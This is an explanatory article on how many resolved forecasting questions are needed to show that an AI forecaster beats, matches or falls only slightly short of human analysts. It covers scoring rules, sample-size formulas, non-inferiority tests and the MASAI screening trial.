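# How much resolved evidence is needed before trusting an AI over human judgment

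## How forecasts are scored against outcomes

AI forecasters are computer systems, most of which now run on large language models, that give probabilities for future events, such as a central bank cutting its rate by June or a ceasefire collapsing. Analysts, officials and traders have long made such forecasts themselves. Before an organisation replaces a person's forecasts with a system's, it needs evidence that the system's are better. That evidence comes from resolved questions, which are forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known.

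Suppose an organisation put the same 100 questions to an AI and to its own analysts, and the AI's average score was slightly better once all the questions had resolved. On the next question, the AI gives 30% and the analysts give 55%, so the organisation must decide which forecast to act on. The AI's lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of two equally good forecasters would still finish ahead by chance, and sometimes the worse forecaster does. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a 2023 simulation by the forecasting platform Metaculus, compared a perfect forecaster, who always gave the true probability, with a rival whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Over 50 independent questions, the rival got the better score about 24% of the time.

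### What makes a question resolvable

A question resolves when the facts clearly answer it as worded. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and prefers one about the country's score in a named report for a named year. Readers should be able to agree, both before and after the event, on what would count. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, and an arbiter had to decide, because the terms didn't specify what "regularly" selling a dish meant or what counted as a restaurant.

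Metaculus does not score questions it marks "ambiguous", where the facts remain unclear, or "annulled", where events overturn one of the question's assumptions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The paper also describes a system of AI agents that writes and resolves questions. When an expert checked 100 of the system's resolutions by hand, four were wrong. The hard cases often require showing that something obscure did not happen, such as the US Treasury adding five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. A few wrong resolutions can matter when the gap between two forecasters is small, so it is worth agreeing beforehand who rules on disputes.

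*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls it the gold standard to ask the forecaster questions that are still open and score the answers once the outcomes are known. A backtest, which uses events that have already happened, is quicker, but knowledge of the outcome can leak into the forecasts.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. He added the squared gap for "rain" to the one for "no rain", so his scores range from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

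The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero at best and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The Brier and log scores are both sometimes reported with the sign flipped, so readers have to check whether higher or lower is better in a given table. Forecasting platforms differ in which score they use. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

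Here are five invented questions from the organisation's set. In each cell the AI's figure comes first and the analysts' second.

| Question | Outcome | Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Analysts' Brier minus AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts its rate by June | Yes | 80% / 70% | 0.04 / 0.09 | −0.22 / −0.36 | +0.05 |
| Ceasefire collapses by June | No | 30% / 40% | 0.09 / 0.16 | −0.36 / −0.51 | +0.07 |
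| Regulator approves the merger | Yes | 90% / 80% | 0.01 / 0.04 | −0.11 / −0.22 | +0.03 |
| Strike ends within the month | Yes | 60% / 50% | 0.16 / 0.25 | −0.51 / −0.69 | +0.09 |
| Minister resigns by June | Yes | 10% / 20% | 0.81 / 0.64 | −2.30 / −1.61 | −0.17 |
| Average | | | 0.222 / 0.236 | −0.70 / −0.68 | +0.014 |

The AI did better on four questions and worse on the resignation. It wins overall under the Brier score but loses under the log score, which penalises confident errors much more heavily, because it had given the resignation only 10%. In a more extreme example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% on something that happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants to forecast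 consequential tail events, where the Brier score is weakest. An organisation can reasonably pick either score, but it should do so before the outcomes come in. Metaculus warns that once people know the results, they can usually find a scoring method that supports the conclusion they prefer.

Under both scores, forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call such scoring rules proper in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. An obvious alternative, a score equal to the probability given to the right answer, is not proper. A forecaster who believes a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by reporting 17%, and 0.80 by reporting 5%.

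### Why one outcome says so little

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof that the Brier score is proper, and the same algebra shows how noisy it is. If an event has true probability q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the left-hand term. The other is chance, and no skill removes it.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 70%, the AI gives 70% and the analysts give 60%. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.21 and the analysts' is 0.22, where lower is better. On a single question, the AI beats the analysts by 0.07 if the event happens and loses to them by 0.13 if it doesn't, so the right forecast gets the worse score three times in ten. Someone who started out thinking 60% and 70% equally likely to be the true probability should, after seeing the event happen, favor 70% by odds of only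 7 to 6, or about 54% confidence, which is too little to justify handing over a decision.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. That is a real virtue, but a forecaster can have it while knowing nothing about any particular case. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that the two things come apart:

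Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

To compute the parts, sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way; it is large when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and depends on the questions alone. (Many authors call miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution" or "refinement". "Resolution" in that sense has nothing to do with questions resolving.)

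Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. One analyst forecasts 30% for every event. Her calibration is perfect, but her discrimination is zero. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21, all from the uncertainty term. A colleague forecasts 20% for half the events, of which 10% happen, and 60% for the other half, of which 50% happen. His forecasts are ten percentage points too high on both halves, which adds 0.01 to his score, but they separate the more likely events from the less likely ones, which subtracts 0.04. His score is 0.21 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.18. His forecasts are more useful for nearly any decision, and his error is consistent enough that someone could correct it.

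A model can be better calibrated than another and still have a worse Brier score. On 1,499 questions about late 2025, Bosse and colleagues found OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018, lower being better). But GPT-5 discriminated better (0.076 against 0.067, higher being better), which outweighed its worse calibration and gave it the better Brier score (0.149 against 0.155, lower being better). A vendor who advertises only calibration leaves out discrimination, which mattered more in this comparison.

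Decomposing the Brier score takes a lot of data. In an example of 64 forecasts in Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition*, the miscalibration term is 0.012, and about two thirds of that comes from eight forecasts of 0%, where two of the events happened. Mixed topics add another difficulty. Murphy's formula suits a repeated event such as rain, but with assorted questions, the question writer chooses whether to ask if a minister will resign or if she will stay. Reversing half the questions this way changes no one's Brier score, but it shifts the base rate and therefore the decomposition. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) addresses this by averaging over the possible choices of which outcome to ask about.

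### Why both must answer the same questions

The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores from different question sets can't be compared directly. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.25 on a set where half the events happen, but 0.09 on a set where one in ten does. An AI that scores 0.12 on the second set has therefore done worse than the base rate, while analysts who score 0.20 on the first have shown some skill. Wilson tells meteorologists in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts* that Brier scores "should not be compared on different samples".

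In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (a different Murphy, 2026) attributes 62% of the variance in performance in his tests to question difficulty. So the basic unit of evidence is the paired difference, the gap between two forecasters' scores on the same question, as in the last column of the table. The resignation surprised both sides, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared surprise. The AI's edge is its true average advantage per question, which the average paired difference estimates.

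### Baselines

Whether an AI forecasts better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. The easiest human baseline to beat is the general public. For *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed people with little or no forecasting experience and took the median answer. "Expert" is a vaguer category, since it may mean someone who knows the subject or someone who forecasts well. Superforecasters are experts in the second sense, because they earned the name through unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Pro forecasters are people with proven forecasting records whom Metaculus pays to set its human baseline. In 2024 it hired ten of them to answer 100 questions that AI systems also faced.

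Other baselines combine many people's judgments. Metaculus' community prediction is a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It beats most of those users individually because their errors partly cancel. Market prices can also serve as forecasts. If a contract that pays $1 on a yes trades at 60 cents, the implied probability is about 60%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov score AI systems by their paired difference from the price on Polymarket, a prediction market. A system that gives 80% when the price is 60% gains 0.12 if the event happens, and one that copies the price scores zero.

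For the organisation in the example, the relevant baseline is its own analysts, who currently make the decisions. The AI could beat the public and still forecast less accurately than the analysts, or it could lose to a market and still be more accurate than they are.

### Reading the gap

In the table, the AI's average advantage was 0.014. The standard error estimates how far such an average would typically be from the true advantage if one drew another set of similar questions. It is the standard deviation of the paired differences (0.105 here) divided by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 0.047. Treating the two columns of Brier scores as unrelated would give 0.18, nearly four times as large.

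A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repetitions, 95% of such ranges would contain the true edge. For the five questions it runs from about −0.12 to +0.14, which is too wide to tell whether the AI has an edge. If the average and spread stayed the same over 100 independent questions, the standard error would fall to about 0.01 and the interval would run from −0.007 to +0.035. Most of that range is in the AI's favour, but it still includes zero.

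The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two forecasters were equally good. Here it is about 0.19, well above the customary threshold of 0.05. People often misread it as the probability that the AI is no better.

A test can miss a real edge, so a p-value of 0.19 also does not show that the two are equal. A test's power is the chance that it detects an edge of a given size if that edge exists. If the AI's true edge were exactly 0.014, a test on 100 questions like these would reach the 0.05 threshold only about one time in four.

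## How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

With 100 questions, the organisation has a one in four chance of detecting an edge of 0.014. It would need about 440 to raise that chance to four in five. The number needed depends on the size of the edge, how much the paired difference varies between questions, and the risk of error the organisation will accept. These calculations treat the questions as independent. Correlated questions provide less information, so a real test usually needs more questions.

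### How much a paired difference varies

Call the AI's forecast p, the human forecast b (for baseline) and the outcome X, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The paired difference in Brier scores, positive when the AI does better, is

d = (b − X)² − (p − X)² = (b² − p²) − 2X(b − p).

The X² terms cancel, so d can take only two values, and they lie 2|b − p| apart. In the earlier example the AI gave 70% and the analysts 60%, and the AI either gained 0.07 or lost 0.13. Those values are 0.20 apart, twice the distance between the forecasts. A yes/no outcome with true probability q has variance q(1 − q), and from this Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive

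variance of d = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

If the true probability is 70%, the variance in the example is 0.0084 and the standard deviation is 0.092. The AI's edge on that question is 0.01, so the standard deviation is about nine times as large as the edge the organisation wants to measure. The variance is greatest for events at even odds and zero when the two forecasts agree.

The formula accounts only for luck in the outcomes. The spread is larger if the AI's edge is large on some questions and negative on others. Once some results are in, the standard deviation of the observed paired differences, as used in the five-question table, is safer. The forecasts in that table were 0.10 apart on every question, so the formula gives a standard deviation of at most 0.10, but the observed one was 0.105.

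### From the variance to a number of questions

With n independent questions, the standard error is the square root of variance/n. Suppose the organisation will call the AI better only if its average lead is at least 1.645 standard errors. Two equally good forecasters would produce a lead that large 5% of the time. (This is a one-sided test, since it looks only for an AI that is better.) If the true edge were exactly 1.645 standard errors, the AI would clear the bar half the time. To clear it 80% of the time, the edge has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in all. Squaring 2.487 and solving for n gives

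n = 6.18 × variance / edge².

Halving the edge therefore quadruples the number of questions. Stricter standards add far fewer. Using the two-sided test behind the p-value in the previous section, which can also detect an AI that is worse, raises 6.18 to 7.85. Keeping the one-sided test but requiring 90% power instead of 80% raises 6.18 to 8.56.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov apply the formula to their Foresight Arena benchmark, assuming events at even odds and forecasts 0.15 from the Polymarket price. The first two columns below are theirs. The third follows from the same assumptions and shows how far, on average, the true probability would have to be from the price, in the direction of the AI's forecast, to produce that edge.

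| True edge | Questions needed | Error in the market price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 9 points |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 11 points |
| 0.02 | 348 | 14 points |
| 0.03 | 155 | 18 points |
| 0.05 | 56 | 24 points |
| 0.10 | 14 | 41 points |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite ForecastBench scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public, a gap of 0.025. An edge of 0.02 is most of that gap. Leads between good AI systems are smaller. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports that its system leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010 on the same questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect Foresight Arena to run about 200 rounds a year, with seven questions in each. At that pace, it would need about a year to detect an edge of 0.01 and four years to detect 0.005.

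They advise waiting for at least 140 resolved forecasts before ranking AI systems. That minimum is lenient by their own formula, since 140 questions would detect an edge of 0.02 a little less than half the time.

The paper also contains a leaderboard, but it comes from a simulation, and its model names, including GPT-5.2, are placeholders. Three of the simulated systems had better information than the market and finished ahead of it by 0.003 to 0.005, yet none of those leads was statistically significant after 350 questions.

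### How the edge depends on the distance between forecasts

The table holds the distance between the forecasts at 0.15 while the edge varies from 0.005 to 0.10. In practice the two are linked. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that the expected gap between two forecasters' scores is the difference between their squared errors in estimating the true probability:

edge = (b − q)² − (p − q)².

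If the AI states the true probability, its own error is zero and the edge is (b − p)², which is 0.0225 at a distance of 0.15. The edge can be larger only if the AI moved from the market price in the right direction but not far enough. At the same distance, an edge of 0.05 would require prices that are wrong by 24 points on average, with the truth always on the AI's side of the price. An edge of 0.10 would require errors as large as pricing a coin flip at 9% or 91%. The 14 questions in the bottom row, and even the 56 above it, are therefore too few to plan a test around.

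For an AI that states the true probability, putting (b − p)² into the sample-size formula gives

n = 24.7 × q(1 − q) / (b − p)²,

which is about 6.2/(b − p)² for events at even odds.

| Distance between the forecasts | Edge of a perfect AI | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | about 275 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | about 620 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | about 2,500 |

Doubling the distance between two forecasts quadruples the edge but only doubles the noise, so larger disagreements take fewer questions to resolve. With 100 questions, even a perfect AI would have to differ from the human forecasts by about 25 percentage points on every question to have an 80% chance of a significant lead. Very likely or very unlikely events need fewer questions at the same distance, about a third as many when the true probability is 90%, but forecasters also tend to disagree less on them.

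Real systems do worse than this because they make their own errors. If the analysts forecast 50%, the AI forecasts 70% and the true probability is 60%, the AI moved in the right direction but has no edge. Smaller overshoots also reduce the edge. When the two forecasts are 0.15 apart, an AI that overshoots by about four percentage points on average has an edge of 0.01 instead of 0.0225, and the number of questions needed rises from 275 to about 1,400.

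On the other hand, the first table overstates how many questions are needed to detect small edges when the forecasts are close together. The best system in the simulated leaderboard had an edge of 0.0049, for which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula requires about 5,800 questions. But that system's forecasts stayed well within 0.15 of the market price, so its paired differences varied less. Using the standard error they report for it reduces the requirement to about 1,200. An organisation planning a test should therefore measure how far the AI's forecasts lie from its analysts', which it can do before any questions resolve, and then decide how many questions to use.

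Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which the AI clearly disagrees with the market. Larger disagreements help because the AI's edge grows faster than the standard error. At one point they write that larger disagreements shrink the standard error, but by their own variance formula they increase it. Leaving out the other questions doesn't make the test much stronger. If a perfect AI agrees with the analysts on four questions out of five and differs by 0.15 on the fifth, it takes about 275 disagreements to detect the edge. That means asking nearly 1,400 questions, whether or not the agreements count in the average. Leaving out the agreements does save the organisation the work of resolving the other 1,100.

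### A perfect forecaster against a noisy one

Nikos Bosse reached similar conclusions by simulation in his Metaculus study, where the worse forecaster won 24% of 50-question contests. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and used them to generate random outcomes. One forecaster stated the true probabilities, and four others stated them with random noise added, at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.

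Bosse added the noise to the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because going from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change of mind than going from 50% to 55%. A typical error turns a true 70% into 59% or 79% at noise level 0.5, and into 46% or 86% at level 1. He then compared the log scores with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average paired difference is too many standard errors from zero to be plausibly explained by chance.

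With the sign flipped so that lower is better, the perfect forecaster averaged 0.501 and the noisiest 0.581. Even with this fairly large difference in skill, 100 questions gave a significant result less than half the time. The noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of 50-question contests. Adapting the sample-size formula to the log score suggests that reaching 80% power would take roughly 220 questions to tell the perfect forecaster from the noisiest, and 800 to tell it from the one at noise level 0.5.

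A reader's comment on the Metaculus essay gives an example that anyone can check with a binomial calculator. Suppose every event has a 45% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 45% and another always says 55%. The second gets the better score whenever more than half of the events happen. The chance of that is 24% with 51 questions and 8% with 201.

Aldous simulated 100-question contests between forecasters who both make errors. A forecaster with typical errors of 10 percentage points beat one with errors of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with errors of 20 points 92% of the time. So if an organisation knows that one of two forecasters is five points more accurate, but not which, the odds are about 3.5 to 1 that the winner of a 100-question contest is the better one. That is useful evidence, but when the better forecaster has a 78% chance of winning, a one-sided significance test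 at the 5% level will detect the difference only about one time in five.

Many real contests are about this size. Metaculus describes 50 questions as typical for a tournament. Partway through its contest in the third quarter of 2024, its top-ranked bot and the Pro forecasters had the equivalent of 47 independent questions in common. The 95% interval for the bot's average lead ran from −14 to +28 points, where zero means equal skill. Metaculus said this was more noise than most people, including its own staff, would expect. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions given to the bots. Paying people to forecast is expensive, which helps explain why the human side of these comparisons stays small.

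Comparisons between AI systems can use far more questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares language models in pairs on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, sampled from more than 600,000. If two models' forecasts are 0.15 apart, 3,000 independent questions could be enough to detect an edge of about 0.007. But this is a backtest, so some of the outcomes may have leaked to the models.

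### Whether an undetectable difference matters

Another reader of Bosse's essay wondered whether it matters which of two forecasters people listen to if 100 questions can't separate them. The reply was that a forecaster who is consistently off by ten percentage points is worse in a way that matters, and that standard tests have difficulty detecting even that.

Suppose insurance against a loss of $100,000 costs $65,000, and the true chance of the loss is 70%. Analysts who estimate 60% will turn the insurance down, which costs the organisation $5,000 on average. The organisation can absorb that once, but if it faces 200 such choices a year, it loses a million dollars a year. It would take about 520 resolved questions to show reliably that an AI that forecast 70% was better than the analysts.

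A difference that 100 questions fail to reveal may still be large, which is another problem with the objection. For events at even odds with forecasts 0.15 apart, the 95% interval after 100 questions extends about 0.03 on either side of the observed average difference in score. So if the AI and the analysts finish level, the AI could still be better or worse by more than the gap between superforecasters and the public. The objection holds when the whole interval lies close to zero, but that takes more questions. An organisation that would accept an AI about as good as its analysts needs a non-inferiority test, with the acceptable shortfall fixed beforehand.

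A third commenter thought Bosse had made the differences in skill too small. Among the top 20 in a recent Metaculus cup, average scores differed by about 0.05, more than half the gap between Bosse's perfect forecaster and his noisiest one. If real differences in skill are that large, fewer questions are enough to tell forecasters apart. But luck alone can easily produce gaps of 0.05 in observed scores over 50 questions. To separate skill from luck, one has to see whether the same people stay ahead on new questions.

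### How well past scores predict later ones

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied human forecasters in two seasons of a geopolitical competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In the first season, 326 volunteers could choose among 188 questions. The researchers scored everyone on the 94 questions that resolved first and again on the 94 that resolved later. The correlation between the two scores was 0.36 to 0.40, depending on how they adjusted for the difficulty and timing of the forecasts. In the second season, with 547 paid participants and 398 questions, the correlation was 0.54 to 0.66.

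If skill doesn't change, a correlation of 0.40 means that luck accounts for 60% of the variation in scores within each half. Someone who finished one standard deviation above average in the first half should expect to finish only 0.4 standard deviations above average in the second. With four times as many questions per person, the variation due to luck would shrink to a quarter of its size, and the correlation would rise to about 0.73. The second season roughly fits this. Participants answered 55 questions on average, up from 14 in the first season, and the same correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.60. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the number of questions may not fully explain the increase.

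Himmelstein and colleagues also checked how soon a track record becomes useful. Once 20 questions had resolved, performance in the tournament predicted later accuracy better than the tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge that participants had taken before the first season. But until about 40 questions had resolved, participants' effort, measured by how many forecasts they had made, was a better predictor than how accurate those forecasts had been.

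The best model combined forecasters' past accuracy with their activity, test results and demographics. After 80 resolved questions, it explained 57% of the variation in their later accuracy, while a version that used simple average scores explained 34%. In the second season, the two models explained 53% and 41% after 200 questions. Much of the improvement over simple averages came from adjusting for when people made their forecasts, since a question gets easier as its deadline approaches. An AI that updates its forecasts every day would therefore have an unfair advantage over analysts who answer once, unless the comparison uses forecasts made at the same time.

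The best-known selection of human forecasters used larger samples. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in an earlier IARPA tournament, asked thousands of people more than 100 questions over about nine months and promoted the top 2% to superforecasters, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Among its forecasters, the correlation between one season's accuracy ranking and the next was 0.37 in one pair of seasons and 0.44 in another.

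Atanasov and Himmelstein split each of 515 forecasters' questions at random into two halves of roughly 21 and report a much higher correlation between the halves, about 0.75. A random split puts questions from the same months into both halves, so anything that helped a forecaster in those months improves both scores. The season rankings also used a different scoring method, and the promotions removed the strongest people from the ordinary leaderboards, which would lower the correlation between seasons. For an organisation deciding whose forecasts to use next year, the correlation between seasons is more relevant, since it depends on skill lasting into a new period.

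Trading profits were less predictive, with earnings rankings in the project's prediction markets correlating at only 0.25 and 0.18 from season to season. Profit depends on the timing and size of bets as well as on forecasting. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a trial in which the same six AI models lost 22.6% on average on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, both prediction markets. A vendor's trading record is therefore a poor substitute for scores on a shared set of questions.

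For people, a short test may reduce the number of resolved questions needed. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test, including tasks on base rates and on updating beliefs from evidence, that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. But the test works because researchers have observed how its results relate to accuracy in people. That link might not hold for an AI that does well on the same tasks, so the AI would need its own record of resolved questions.

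The tournament correlations also come from large crowds whose participants varied widely in care and skill. Ranking people in such a crowd is easier than separating two good forecasters, because the differences in skill are larger relative to luck. An organisation comparing an AI with capable analysts should therefore expect to need more questions than it takes to tell a tournament's strong participants from its weak ones.

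## Testing whether the AI is better, as good or no worse

If an AI is much cheaper or faster than an organisation's analysts, it may be enough for it to be about as accurate as they are, or only slightly less so. Showing that the AI is better, about as good, or only slightly worse requires a different test in each case. A statistical test can only reject a hypothesis, so supporting a claim means showing that the data rule out its opposite. In the table below, m is the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall in accuracy the organisation would accept.

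| Claim | Hypothesis to reject | Interval for the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority: the AI is better | The edge is zero or negative | Entirely above 0 |
| Equivalence: the two differ by less than m | One of them is better by m or more | Entirely between −m and +m |
| Non-inferiority: the AI is worse by less than m, if at all | The AI is worse by m or more | Entirely above −m |

A 5% risk of error calls for a 90% interval, which leaves 5% beyond each end. In the 100-question example, the AI led by 0.014 on average, with a 90% interval from −0.003 to +0.031. With a margin of 0.01, fixed beforehand, the organisation can conclude that the AI is non-inferior. It can't conclude that the AI is better, because the interval includes zero. It also can't conclude that the two are equivalent, because the AI may be ahead by more than 0.01.

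Failing to find a difference between the AI and human forecasters does not show that the AI is better, as good or no worse. A test with fewer questions is more likely to find no difference, so accepting that result as evidence of equality would reward small tests. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater as "statistically indistinguishable" from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench, but its abstract calls the performance "equal". The second claim is stronger, and a reader who wants to rely on it needs a margin and an interval that fits inside it.

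### The paired t-test and the bootstrap

The interval usually comes from a paired t-test, which Bosse used in his simulation. The test divides the average paired difference by its standard error and compares this ratio with a t distribution, which requires a larger ratio when the sample is small. In the five-question example, the ratio is 0.30 and would have to reach 2.78 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. With 100 questions, it is 1.33 and would have to reach 1.98.

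The test assumes that the questions are independent and that the average difference would follow a bell curve if one repeated the exercise. The second assumption is usually safe with enough questions, but many may be needed if the differences are skewed. Suppose 20 unlikely events each have a 5% chance of happening, and the analysts give each one 5% while the AI gives 1%. The AI's score is better by 0.0024 when an event doesn't happen and worse by 0.078 when one does. The AI is the worse forecaster, but there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 events happens. The AI would then lead by the same amount on every question, so the standard deviation would be zero and the test would show no uncertainty that the AI is better.

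The paired bootstrap doesn't assume a bell curve. A computer picks one question's paired difference at random, puts it back, and picks again until it has as many differences as there are questions, then averages them. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. This interval can be lopsided when the data are, which is an advantage over the t-test.

But the bootstrap can only reuse the surprises already in the data. For the five questions in the table, its interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.07, much narrower than the t-test's. About a third of the draws leave out the minister's resignation, and none includes a bigger upset. In the example with 20 unlikely events, if none happens, all the slips have the same number and the bootstrap gives the same wrong answer as the t-test. One check for either method is to remove the most extreme question and recalculate.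 Without the resignation, the AI's lead in the table rises from 0.014 to 0.06, so the result depends heavily on a single event.

### Forecasts that overlap in time

Both methods go wrong if neighbouring results move together. Suppose the AI and the analysts forecast every Monday whether the oil price will be above $80 four weeks later. Consecutive forecasts share three weeks of news, so one shock can favour the same side four times in a row. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for such series in 1995. Its input is the score differences in order of time, and as *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) explains, it is a t-statistic with a different variance:

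DM = average difference / √(long-run variance / T),

where T is the number of forecasts. The long-run variance is the ordinary variance plus twice the covariances between differences one period apart, two periods apart, and so on. If each week's news matters equally in the oil example, the correlations are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the long-run variance is four times the ordinary one. The standard error doubles, and 100 weekly forecasts are worth about 25 independent ones.

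The user has to decide how many covariances to include. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), the errors of ideal forecasts made k steps ahead are related over at most k − 1 steps, which means three weeks here. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning models with the Phillips curve, a traditional economic model of inflation, follows this rule but, as is common, gives distant covariances less weight. In the oil example, that weighting would make the long-run variance 2.75 times the ordinary one instead of four times. *Forecasting in the Fog* also applies a correction for small samples. For forecasts four steps ahead, it shrinks the test statistic by 2% with 200 observations and by 18% with 20.

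The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that the average difference and its variability stay the same over time and that the dependence between differences fades quickly. An update to the AI halfway through could break the first assumption. Even when both hold, the estimate of the long-run variance is noisy in small samples, and *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) warns that the false-positive rate can then differ noticeably from the intended 5%. The paper's remedy is to compare the statistic with a different distribution that allows for this noise. The test also needs a regular series, so it is of little use for one-off questions that depend on the same war but resolve months apart.

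### A worked non-inferiority test

To show that the AI is not worse by 0.01 or more, the organisation needs its average result to be far enough above −0.01, instead of above zero. The margin therefore adds to the edge in the sample-size formula:

n = 6.18 × variance / (edge + margin)².

If the two forecasters are equally good, the standard deviation of the paired differences is 0.15 and the margin is 0.01, then n is 6.18 × 0.0225 / 0.0001, or about 1,400 questions. The standard error would be 0.004, and the AI would pass if its average result were above about −0.003, so it could do slightly worse than the analysts and still pass.

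An AI that is truly better by 0.01 would need only about 350 questions for the same 80% chance of passing. One that is worse by 0.005, a gap the organisation has said it would accept, would need about 5,600. Showing equivalence takes more questions than showing non-inferiority, about 1,900 for two equal forecasters, because the test has to rule out a large difference in both directions. Most handovers don't need an equivalence test, since nobody would object to an AI that was much better.

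The test also needs fewer questions when the two forecasts are close together. With a standard deviation of 0.05, about 155 are enough. This smaller sample is legitimate if the AI reached similar forecasts by itself. But if the AI could see the analysts' forecasts during the test, it could pass by copying them, which it could no longer do once the analysts were gone.

### Who should set the margin

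Doubling the margin cuts the number of questions needed to a quarter, so a vendor has an interest in a wide margin. The people responsible for the decisions should set the margin in writing before any outcomes are known, based on how much a worse forecast would harm them.

Suppose each decision is whether to pay for protection against a loss of $100,000, and the price is equally likely to be anything from zero to that amount. A Brier shortfall of 0.01 then costs an average of $500 per decision, or 0.5% of the loss. Over 200 decisions a year, that is $100,000. If replacing the analysts would save only $60,000 a year, the margin should be no more than 0.006, and the test needs about 3,900 questions instead of 1,400. The cost per decision can also be much higher than the average. In the earlier insurance example, the analysts' forecasts had the same 0.01 shortfall relative to the AI's, which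 cost $5,000 per decision because the price lay between the two forecasts.

The margin also has to be smaller than the analysts' lead over any free alternative. For example, superforecasters led the general public by 0.025 on ForecastBench, so with a margin of 0.03, the public would pass a large enough test as no worse than superforecasters. If the organisation later replaces the AI with a newer one, it should compare the new one with the original human baseline. Otherwise five replacements, each allowed to be 0.01 worse than the one before, could add up to a loss of almost 0.05.

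### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial used a non-inferiority test, a method long used in medicine, to decide whether AI can take over part of radiologists' work. In standard breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Under the alternative described in the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists also saw the scores and the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

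The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial would succeed if the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI than without it. According to the registration, this rule was chosen by weighing interval cancers against workload, and the AI would be called superior only if the rate was lower by a statistically and clinically significant amount.

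Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, and the analysis excluded 19 of them. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

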